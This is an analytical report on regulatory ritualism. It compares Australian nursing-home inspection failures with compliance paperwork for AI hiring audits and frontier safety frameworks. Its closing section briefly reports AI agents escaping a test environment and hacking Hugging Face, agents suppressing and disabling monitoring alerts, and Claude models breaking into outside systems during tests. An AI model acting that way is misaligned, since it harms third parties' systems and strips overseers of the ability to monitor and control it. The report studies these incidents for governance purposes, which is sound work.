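The review blamed the design of accreditation more than individual inspectors. To meet one of the 44 outcomes, for example, a home had to document its "vision, values, philosophy, objectives and commitment to quality", which it could do without having good managers. The outcomes did not explicitly address physical restraint, although regulators had known for years that it was a problem. Carnell and Paterson also thought some inspectors lacked the skill or time to look closely at care.

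Carnell and Paterson then examined 57 homes that the department had sanctioned in the previous decade. All but three later returned to three-year accreditation. Two of the exceptions had closed, and the third case was too recent to judge. More than 80 per cent of the sanctioned homes returned to three years faster than Oakden did, so the agency had watched Oakden for longer than it usually watched sanctioned homes. They conclude that the agency had followed its own rules and that the rules were wrong. A ward full of people with severe dementia needed frequent visits however well it had done at the last audit.

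Some providers told the review that Oakden was unique because the state ran it as a mental health service. Carnell and Paterson accepted that it was unusual, but pointed out that about half of all nursing-home residents had dementia and that any home could have made many of the same mistakes. They still thought that Australian care was generally good, partly because the federal complaints commissioner had received only 3,656 complaints in a year and had referred 501 matters to the other regulators. This is weak evidence, because the Spriggs family never complained to the commissioner, so even their case would not have appeared in the figures.

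The review recommended that a single new regulator handle accreditation, enforcement and complaints. It said that after a home's first accreditation, all visits should be unannounced and last at least two days, with more visits to homes at higher risk. It also proposed compulsory quality indicators, star ratings, limits on restraint and a scheme for reporting serious incidents. Carnell later went further, saying at a conference that she could not see the point of re-accrediting homes once unannounced visits were based on risk, according to the aged-care news site HelloCare (2018).

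### Bupa

By September 2019, 45 of the 72 Australian homes run by Bupa, an international health company, had failed standards. At the national failure rate for 2015, only one or two would have failed. The figures are not fully comparable, because inspectors had become stricter after Oakden and may have been paying Bupa particular attention. But the higher failure rate under stricter inspection also suggests that the earlier pass rate had depended heavily on how hard inspectors looked.

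The Weekly SOURCE, a trade publication, reported that one Bupa home failed 22 of the 44 outcomes seven months after passing them all and receiving three more years of accreditation. The Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission's *Bupa Roseville* reports 31 failures at another home after an audit in June 2019. The first home's earlier audit probably missed a good deal. Care can get worse quickly if a good manager leaves, but that alone is unlikely to take a home from meeting every outcome to failing half of them in seven months.

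The Conversation's *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis* puts much of the blame on timid regulators. Responsive regulation assumes that most companies want to comply. The article argues that this assumption may not hold when a company is, or believes it is, too big to fail. A regulator would find it hard to close dozens of homes at once.

This makes the threat of closure even less credible. But Australia had never really used the upper part of the pyramid that Braithwaite and colleagues recommend. They had criticised its weak enforcement in 2007, when closures were rarer in Australia than in England or the United States. The Bupa case is therefore better evidence against persuasion without a credible threat than against responsive regulation as a whole.

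### The Royal Commission and the case for more staff

In 2018 the government set up a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry. Its final report of March 2021 made 148 recommendations and estimated that at least one in three people using aged care had received substandard care. Six years before the report, accreditation figures had suggested that about one home in 45 was failing at least one outcome. The first figure is a share of people and the second a share of homes, but the contrast is still hard to reconcile with a reliable inspection system.

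The Royal Commission offered a simpler explanation than ritualism for much of the bad care. Governments had held down spending for decades, and homes did not have enough trained staff. Researchers at the University of Wollongong, led by Kathy Eagar, told the Commission that more than half of residents lived in homes whose staffing would earn only one or two stars on the American scale. Residents had also become older and sicker. In *Death in a five star nursing home*, Connolly (2014) had reported critics' concerns that the number of registered nurses was falling while residents' needs grew. She described two homes that remained fully accredited after coroners made damning findings about residents' deaths.

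Staff shortages can explain why a resident waits for hours to go to the toilet, but not why an inspector then decides that the home has met every outcome. Ritualism better explains that decision, and weak enforcement better explains what happened when inspectors did find something wrong. The three can reinforce one another. A nurse with too many residents has less time for them if she must also prepare for an audit, and a regulator that believes the audit has no reason to ask for more nurses.

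Oakden shows how hard it is to separate these causes. A lack of money doesn't explain many of its worst practices. Staff rejected evidence against the restraints they used, and leaving someone on the floor as a matter of routine suggests a problem beyond workload. But when the wards became federally funded in 1998, they had to provide the same specialist services with less money, and Groves could not find out what had happened to the state's regular funding. Extra advisers and frequent visits in 2008 improved the audit results but did not bring lasting change. A permanent increase in skilled staff might have done more.

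### The reforms, 2018 to 2025

The government began to act on Carnell and Paterson's review before the Royal Commission had finished.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | Re-accreditation audits become unannounced |
| January 2019 | The Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission takes over accreditation and complaints, and a year later enforcement |
| July 2019 | Eight new standards replace the four old ones, and quality indicators become compulsory |
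| April 2021 | Homes must report serious incidents, such as assaults and neglect, to the commission |
| December 2022 | The government publishes star ratings |
| October 2023 | Minimum care minutes become compulsory |
| November 2025 | A new Aged Care Act and seven strengthened standards take effect |

One care worker described the preparation for announced audits to Carnell and Paterson as the "pre-accreditation shuffle", with fresh paint, new garden furniture, extra staff on the day and blanks in the paperwork filled in. Unannounced audits made this last-minute preparation harder, but they do less to expose false records.

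The first compulsory quality indicators covered pressure injuries, physical restraint and unplanned weight loss. They give more information about residents than a statement of the home's values does. But each home collects its own figures, so homes are tempted to leave cases out, as they are in the United States.

The star ratings combine four parts. At their launch, interviews with residents counted for 33 per cent of the total, compliance with standards for 30, staffing for 22 and quality indicators for 15. Homes themselves supplied the data on staffing and quality indicators, which together made up 37 per cent. The interviews are an improvement on the American ratings, which have none, but they are less useful for people with severe dementia, the group at risk at Oakden.

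Care minutes respond most directly to the complaint about staffing. Since October 2024 homes have had to provide an average of 215 minutes of care per resident per day, including 44 from a registered nurse. Each home's own target depends on its residents' needs. A home with 60 residents and an average target must provide:

60 × 215 = 12,900 minutes, or 215 hours of care a day

60 × 44 = 2,640 minutes, or 44 hours of registered nursing a day

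That is about 27 eight-hour shifts, and nurses must work five or six of them. A home cannot meet the target by writing a policy, and more staff time gives residents at least a chance of better care. But the minutes do not show what staff did in that time. A home could also reach its target by reclassifying employees or by cutting other workers, such as cleaners, whose hours don't count.

The standards changed twice. In a draft of the 2019 version, each standard began with a result in the resident's words, such as "I am treated with dignity and respect", and then listed what the organisation had to demonstrate. The Royal Commission wanted more detail, and the strengthened standards of 2025 have separate sections on clinical care and food. Detailed clinical guidance might have helped inspectors at Oakden, but more detail will help only if inspectors have time to check it. Adding detail also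 resembles the American response to scandals, and Australian inspectors had once agreed closely with each other when using 31 broad standards.

### Relational regulation

Valerie Braithwaite, who had developed the motivational postures, joined the expert panel that advised the government on its new system. In the Australian Department of Health's *Valerie Braithwaite on relational regulation*, she describes regulation as "steering the flow of events" and says that staff, families and residents do this as well as officials. One resident may want a quiet home and another a noisy one full of young people. No law can specify the right amount of noise, so someone has to ask the residents.

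She recommends solving problems quickly and, wherever possible, in conversation, because an old person may not have weeks to wait for a reply to a written complaint. The meeting that plans a resident's care is a good place to start. If the home doesn't hold one, or excludes or silences the resident, she wants the regulator to step in. She rejects the idea that this approach is soft, and says that inspectors should visit the home often when a serious problem persists. The Australian Department of Health's *Feeling connected the key to regulating aged care* set out her advice during a public consultation in 2023, along with plans to give the regulator stronger powers.

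Her team's earlier findings on respectful disapproval give this advice some support. Following it would also help inspectors notice when a care plan means nothing to the person it describes. But a home can turn a meeting into a ritual as easily as it can a form, by inviting the resident and then reading out decisions the staff have already made. Oakden's residents often could not speak for themselves. For residents like them, relational regulation depends on relatives or advocates, and on regulators who pass on what they hear.

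### Early evidence on the new system

The government has also created an Inspector-General of Aged Care to check on its reforms. The Inspector-General's *2025 Progress Report* (2025) examined whether the reforms were on course to transform the system as the Royal Commission had intended. It concluded that, on balance, they were not, according to AHPA's *Inspector-General of Aged Care Progress Report finds sector transformation not achieved*. Natalie Siegel-Brown, then the Inspector-General, called the reforms fragmented and retrofitted, according to The Weekly SOURCE's *Implementation of Royal Commission report “not on track”* (2025).

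The new Act gives older people rights, including a right to aged care based on assessed need. SBS News' *The new Aged Care Act and the 'unintended consequences' preventing transformational change* reports that it aims to address 58 of the 148 recommendations. According to OPAN's *Landmark report from Inspector-General of Aged Care shines spotlight on sector challenges* (2025), one of the Inspector-General's main criticisms was that the Act includes rights but no robust way to enforce them. Without robust enforcement, a home could display the list of rights and change little else.

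These judgements concern the design and progress of the reforms as they stood on 1 January 2025, ten months before the Act took effect, so the Inspector-General's report cannot show what the Act has done for residents. A rise in star ratings or reported care minutes would not be enough to show that the Act had helped them, because homes supply part of that information. Hospital records would be a better test, as they were for falls in American homes.

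The early complaints under the new Act have mostly been about home care. HelloCare's *Inspector-General sounds alarm as aged care sector’s frustrations boil over* (2026) describes widespread discontent in submissions to two Senate inquiries three months after the changes. Restraint remains a concern in nursing homes, and the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *IGAC Insights* (2026) lists it among the office's continuing work. In mid-2026 the office was still planning the legally required review of how far the government has carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations.

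## Compliance paperwork in AI companies and New York's hiring-audit law

The nursing-home researchers went along on inspections, so they could compare a home's files with what they saw on its wards. Hardly anyone has studied AI companies this way. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how people in industry try to make AI systems fair, safe and transparent. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 surveys and 26 workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work, so most of the evidence is what staff say about their paperwork.

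### A startup prepares for the EU AI Act

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) offers one of the closest looks inside a company. It describes how a startup with about ten people in development and related roles prepared for the European Union's AI Act, which requires technical documentation, risk management, logging and human oversight for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The startup made AI software for training and supporting industrial workers. Its products were not high-risk, but its managers wanted to be ready in case stricter requirements applied later. Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer, and Papakyriakopoulos had no connection with it.

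They drew 14 requirements from the Act. In November 2025, seven engineers and developers and a product owner discussed them for 90 minutes. Working in three groups, they noted what the company already did about each requirement and suggested ways to meet it. Then they placed each suggestion on a grid by its impact and the effort it would take, and discussed it until everyone agreed.

| Requirements | Impact | Effort | How staff saw them |
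|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and human oversight | Mostly high | Mostly low | Useful to customers, and partly in place already |
| Performance evaluation, including logging | High | High | Useful for finding and fixing faults |
| Technical documentation, risk management and data governance | Low | High | Mainly for auditors, or too unclear to act on |

Staff took a requirement seriously when they could see that it helped users or their own work. For example, developers had relied on customers' often incomplete descriptions of errors, so the team already wanted a tool to trace what the software had done. The same tool could meet the Act's logging requirement.

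Developers called the value of technical documentation beyond compliance "negligible" and worried about keeping it up to date. They already looked for risks when they tested and reviewed code, so a formal risk-management process seemed to them like extra work for an auditor's benefit. The company used other firms' models instead of training its own, and staff couldn't work out what the data-governance rules required of them. The EU had promised small companies a simplified documentation form, but it was still unavailable eighteen months after the Act became law.

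These ratings show how useful the requirements seemed to the participants. Developers learn little from a description of a system they built, but a new colleague or an auditor may depend on it. The exercise did not test whether formal risk management reduces risk.

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos warn that staff who see a requirement as box-ticking will treat it that way. That would be documentation ritualism, but the study mostly recorded opinions about work the company had yet to do. Better evidence of ritualism comes from before the workshop, when the company held a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, yet its AI governance existed mainly in Jarvers's head and in documents that colleagues rarely used. This resembles the Chicago care plans that homes kept for inspectors and away from care assistants. But a ten-person company may reasonably leave compliance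 to one employee, and seven of the eight participants agreed that the requirements competed with product quality for time and resources.

Some participants became more positive about governance, and one now saw it "less like a necessary evil". Politeness may partly explain this, because they were talking to a colleague whose job was governance. They also gave documentation low ratings in front of him, which makes those ratings more convincing. The researchers followed the work for only eight weeks, too short to know whether the change in attitude lasted.

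### Symbolic compliance

Deng and colleagues use the term "symbolic compliance" for companies that set up committees, documents and reviews to satisfy a regulator without materially changing their practices or the risks. They borrow the idea from legal research. Edelman found that American employers responded to anti-discrimination law by creating personnel procedures, which courts accepted as evidence of diligence even where practices stayed the same. Waldman later found a similar pattern in privacy compliance.

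Symbolic compliance overlaps with ritualism but can occur without it. A company might keep a procedure's purpose in mind and still comply only symbolically, because its staff don't know how to do better or because its lawyers want something to show a court.

Deng and colleagues write only that this pattern "may already be emerging" in AI companies. Much of their evidence is practitioners' fears that reviews and documents will become box-ticking exercises, so it does not establish how often this happens. They also describe studies of finance, human resources and healthcare in which organisations formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it.

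Lack of skill and resources can explain much of this. More than 120 of the 161 papers reported that practitioners lacked expertise or training, and more than 120 reported that companies prioritized other AI work. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then used the results to defend their model. People who have never learned to choose a measure may sincerely believe that more measures make a better test, so what looks like scientific ritualism, the imitation of good science, may come from a lack of training.

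The review also found progress. Studies from before 2023 often described documentation as absent or improvised, while later ones more often found standard procedures and specialised staff. Practitioners used existing and expected regulation to persuade managers to pay for this work, so a law that produces a lot of paperwork may also lead companies to fund testing.

Most of the studies examined older kinds of AI that classify or predict, and the reviewers call for more research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The findings may not apply to the safety documents of the leading developers, because those companies have far more money and specialist staff than a startup.

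### What New York asks of employers

Anyone can read the compliance documents that New York City's Local Law 144 requires, because employers have to publish them. The city passed the law in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. It covers software that scores or selects candidates for a job or promotion. An independent auditor must test the software for bias every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates that it uses the software.

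The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. For a tool that selects applicants, the calculation is:

selection rate = applicants the tool advances ÷ all applicants in the group

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

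In nursing-home terms, Local Law 144 sets a paperwork requirement and no outcome standard. It does not require a tool to reach an impact ratio of 0.8 or any other figure. An employer whose tool has a very low ratio complies by posting it, and skipping the audit breaks the law even if the tool is fair. The law's supporters hoped that publicity, informed applicants and the threat of discrimination cases would push employers towards fairer tools.

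The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software but have different duties, depending on how they describe their decisions.

### Few audits in public view

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for employers' audit reports and notices in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. The researchers found audit reports for 18 of the 391 employers and notices for 13. Some employers had no openings in the city at the time, but the share with audit reports was similarly low among those that did (14 of 267).

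Outsiders cannot tell whether the remaining employers broke the law, because a missing audit is not necessarily a breach. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation and list seven possible reasons for finding no audit. Only some of these reasons resemble anything seen in nursing homes.

| Possible reason | Nearest explanation |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | It has nothing to audit |
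| It hasn't heard of the law | Ignorance |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | An honest reading of a difficult definition, or game-playing |
| It is still looking for an auditor | A shortage of auditors in a new industry |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to reduce legal risk | A calculated breach |
| It has an audit and notifies applicants by email or post | Compliance with the notice requirement |
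| It has put the documents where few people will look | Legal ritualism, or a badly organised website |

Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have changed their hiring process to avoid the law, which would be game-playing, but their answers don't show whether any did.

There is more evidence of calculated breaches. In related interviews, several auditing firms said they had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation could cost at most $547,500 a year. Publishing a poor impact ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer more. An employer that hides its audit for this reason resembles Kagan and Scholz's amoral calculator more than a ritualist, who would have posted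 it.

The law also affected some employers that posted nothing. One told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had stopped using the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. These employers did change their conduct, but applicants benefit only if the people or methods that replace the software are fairer.

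### What the posted audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had earlier found only nine low ratios among 386. These results conflict less than they seem to, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one is enough to put it in the 53 per cent. The later collection was also much larger.

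About 75 per cent of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16 per cent used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records for a meaningful analysis. Some auditors created this data by giving imaginary applicants random scores. If an auditor draws every group's scores from the same range, the impact ratios will be near 1 for any reasonably large sample, however biased the real tool is.

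An audit of random numbers is the closest match in this evidence to the care plans with easy goals. It fits scientific ritualism well because it has the form of a scientific test, but applicants and the employer learn nothing about the tool from it. The auditor's motives are less clear. Auditors have described difficulty getting the data they need, and one who can't get real scores may use invented ones to finish the job.

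Audits that used real records also had problems. Auditors may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit containing little or none of its own data. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Several employers posted results that seemed to come from the same analysis.

In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. Suppose that, in the earlier example, another 20 applicants had not given their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 120 = 0.375 and their impact ratio 0.75, below the four-fifths mark. If the tool advanced all 20 women instead, the ratio would be about 1.08.

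Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave the number of missing applicants. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8, but that assumes all the missing applicants belonged to the group whose ratio was being calculated, which is unlikely. The figure fell to 28 per cent when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others. These are possibilities rather than findings of discrimination, but they show that a reported ratio of 0.9 proves little when applicants are missing.

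Some companies made large claims anyway. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Power's phrase "ritual of comfort" fits because the audit gave reassurance that its published results could not support.

Weak audits are partly due to the law itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A conscientious auditor and a careless one can both follow the rules and produce very different documents.

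### How the city looked for breaches

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. According to Wright and colleagues, the department had to rely on complaints because the law gave it no power to open investigations on its own. The researchers knew of no complaints at the time. Applicants who never learn that software rejected them have little reason to complain.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work in December 2025. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The department had particular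 trouble finding breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a statement from the Comptroller's office reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

The compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that, among 32 companies, the department had found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's team found 17 potential ones. Even if the department's case was among the 17, the two reviews agreed on only about 6 per cent of the problems, about as little as the state and federal nursing-home teams in Wisconsin did. The comparison is rough, because the Comptroller's team did not prove that its 17 cases broke the law.

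The department's checks could have been a ritual, in which officials looked for a document and did nothing more. They could also have failed because officials lacked the technical skill to recognise a hiring tool, or because the definition let employers avoid disclosing such tools. The record would look much the same in all three cases. A city official looking at a careers page may not know that there is anything to inspect, whereas a nursing-home inspector knows that a home has residents and can walk in to see them.

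DCI Consulting, a firm that carries out these audits, says the city promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and the law firm expects more aggressive enforcement generally. More staff could help officials find missing audits, but would not make an audit of random scores more informative.

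### When documentation helps

AI companies still have reason to write things down. An auditor can test a finished system but often cannot reconstruct why its developers chose certain data or decided that a risk was acceptable, and staff forget such details.

In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), Winecoff and Bogen examined 37 proposed ways of documenting AI and 22 empirical studies. They identify four ways documentation could help: informing people who use a system later, helping different teams work together, prompting staff to think about ethics, and improving development and oversight in general. They acknowledge that little direct evidence links documents to better governance. Only eight of the 37 proposals came with empirical evidence on how they worked.

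In one study, practitioners who received documentation about a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting. Those without it often noticed similar concerns once the researchers asked. The documentation apparently helped people notice problems, but both groups struggled to turn their concerns into a plan of action.

In another study, Wikipedia communities used documentation as part of a discussion about which values an AI model should reflect and which trade-offs to accept, and participants made better-informed decisions about the design. The discussion may have mattered as much as the document, as it did when Australian inspectors debated all 31 standards before rating a home. Practitioners also tend to skim a document and then talk to the people who built the system, which is much harder when a business buys its model from another company.

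The people who write documentation often don't benefit from it, which helps explain the startup's low ratings. Employers may also give staff little credit for writing it. Under time pressure, some practitioners leave questions blank or reuse text from a document about a different system. A copied description can be as misleading as a false turning chart, but haste explains the copying at least as well as ritualism does.

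Companies can get more reliable records by having staff write them during development, before they forget the reasons for their choices. Software can fill in some technical details and keep them current, but a person usually has to supply the reasons for a decision. Deng and colleagues found that some companies had made good documentation part of employees' performance targets, which kept people working on it. Such a target could also reward length or neatness, much as Illinois rewarded nursing homes for pictures on walls, unless someone checks the documents against the systems they describe.

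Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found, instead of demanding exhaustive reports. A company could still invent its reasons afterwards, but a regulator could ask to see the changes it made to the system, as a good nursing-home inspector asks to see the resident as well as the care plan.

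## Safety frameworks and model reports of the leading AI developers

The largest AI developers write two main kinds of document about severe risks. A safety framework sets out how a company will assess and limit the dangers of its models, and a model report describes the tests and safeguards for one model. Several companies have published frameworks voluntarily since 2023, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). California and the European Union have since included such documents in their rules, and in September 2026 six companies made further promises to the White House.

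### What developers have to write

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, gives the full text. The bill's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each of these companies must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten matters, such as its thresholds for recognising dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors and its cybersecurity. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

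When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how much outsiders were involved. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

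Like New York's Local Law 144, SB 53 has no outcome standard. It does not say how safe a model has to be, and a company complies by choosing its own thresholds and keeping to them. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the approach "very light-touch". According to another analysis from the California Legislature, lawmakers narrowed the bill by, among other changes, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and keeping the internal assessments from the public. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

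The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers similar topics. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies whose models pose systemic risks can sign the Code to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The chapter also asks for a report on each model, explaining why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable, and for reports of serious incidents. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the Act in another way.

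The White House accord is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

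| | SB 53 | EU Code, safety chapter | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company provides | Framework, model reports, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Framework, model reports, incident reports | Safety team, auditor, control standards, board review |
| Who sees it | The public, but only the state for incidents and internal risks | Mainly the AI Office | Mainly the auditor and the board |
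| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

### Who checks the documents

California's Office of Emergency Services has to review the incident reports that developers send, but SB 53 does not assign anyone to check a framework or a model report. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation and apply when a company fails to publish a required document, misleads the public, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own framework. For a company large enough to have these duties, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. By the logic of the deterrence trap, a single penalty of that size would not stop a calculating company from committing a breach worth more than $1 million to it, even if detection were certain.

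The law's definition of a reportable incident soon proved narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, the law's author, considers the omission a mistake. Nearly all the incidents that companies must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

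California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its internal policies and withheld details of other incidents from investigators. A company spokesman replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a challenge every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The allegations are unproven, but the case shows that developers can be sued over safety promises that no AI law required them to make.

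The companies choose and pay the auditors who carry out checks under the accord. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The government may later demand more. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord legally binding.

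### What the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and OpenAI was second with 33. Meta scored 21, Google DeepMind 20, xAI 16 and Cohere, the lowest, 8. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most could have promised much more without devising new commitments.

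Many of the low scores come from noncommittal or vague wording. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or described the risk they would tolerate as "acceptable" without saying how to measure it. Seven of the 12 companies mentioned no internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

These scores measure what companies put in writing, so a developer with strict habits can score badly if its document is short, and one that does little can score well by promising a lot. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Their reviewers discussed the scores until few disagreements remained, so it is unknown how closely a separate team's scores would have matched theirs. Another assessor, AI Lab Watch,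 gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, although it also considered evidence beyond the frameworks.

### Conduct that resembles the five postures

Readers cannot be certain of a company's posture from its documents, because people with different attitudes may write the same thing. But some conduct is closer to what we would expect from a committed manager, and some to game-playing.

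A developer's disclosure looks most like commitment when it reports bad news that outsiders would probably have missed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests, and judged the behaviour misaligned. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's announcement of the July attack is weaker evidence of commitment, because Hugging Face already knew about the break-in. Both companies also chose what to disclose, and a company may publish bad news because it expects the news to leak.

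The Attorney General then cited OpenAI's October report in his case against the company. He could hardly ignore it, but other developers may conclude that candid reports will be used against them. Nursing homes had a similar reason to hide failures, because a home that invented the minutes of a meeting got the same deficiency as one that admitted not holding it. SB 53 likewise sets the same maximum penalty for concealing an incident as for failing to follow a safety framework.

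Capitulation is harder to identify. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the older policy because it was more comprehensive. Writing a less comprehensive document for the regulator is consistent with capitulation, which means doing what the rule says and no more. Anthropic said the older policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond what the law required, which would be closer to commitment. Keeping the two documents separate may also reduce the company's legal risk, if breaking a promise made only in the voluntary policy doesn't count as breaking the framework required by law.

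Cohere explains in its framework that it leaves out nuclear risks and models that copy themselves because research on how likely these are is still immature. A company that only wanted to have a document would not have needed to give a reason, so the filing may be more than minimal despite Cohere's low score.

Several companies have rewritten the commitments in their safety frameworks. In February 2025, xAI said that outside experts would test its safeguards and that it would notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the August version, it dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by whether AI could substantially speed up AI research, for example by doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024. In the next version of its framework, it replaced the example and dates with a reference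 to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function", and let itself consider how much risk a model added compared with competitors' models.

A vaguer threshold makes a later breach harder to prove, which would suit a game-player, but the change could also be an honest correction if the old figure was arbitrary. Google DeepMind said its revision strengthened the framework, and it did add a threshold for harmful manipulation. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally, but it published its reasons at length, so outsiders can dispute them. SB 53 now requires large developers to justify such changes. The law cannot have caused xAI's change, which came a month before the governor signed it.

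Meta is a clear case of resistance. In July 2025 it publicly refused to sign the EU Code, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Like the resistant directors of nursing, Meta objected to the regulator's method without rejecting the whole aim. Its own framework scored highest of the 12 for describing how a model might contribute to a catastrophe.

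OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it became law. In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*; Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Resistant directors of Australian nursing homes sometimes dropped their resistance after an inspector had listened to them, whereas OpenAI changed its position after an embarrassing failure of its own. Stricter rules might also burden its smaller competitors more heavily. Whatever its motive, no single label describes OpenAI well, because it has opposed the law, asked for a stronger version, published damaging findings about itself and, according to the Attorney General, obstructed an investigation.

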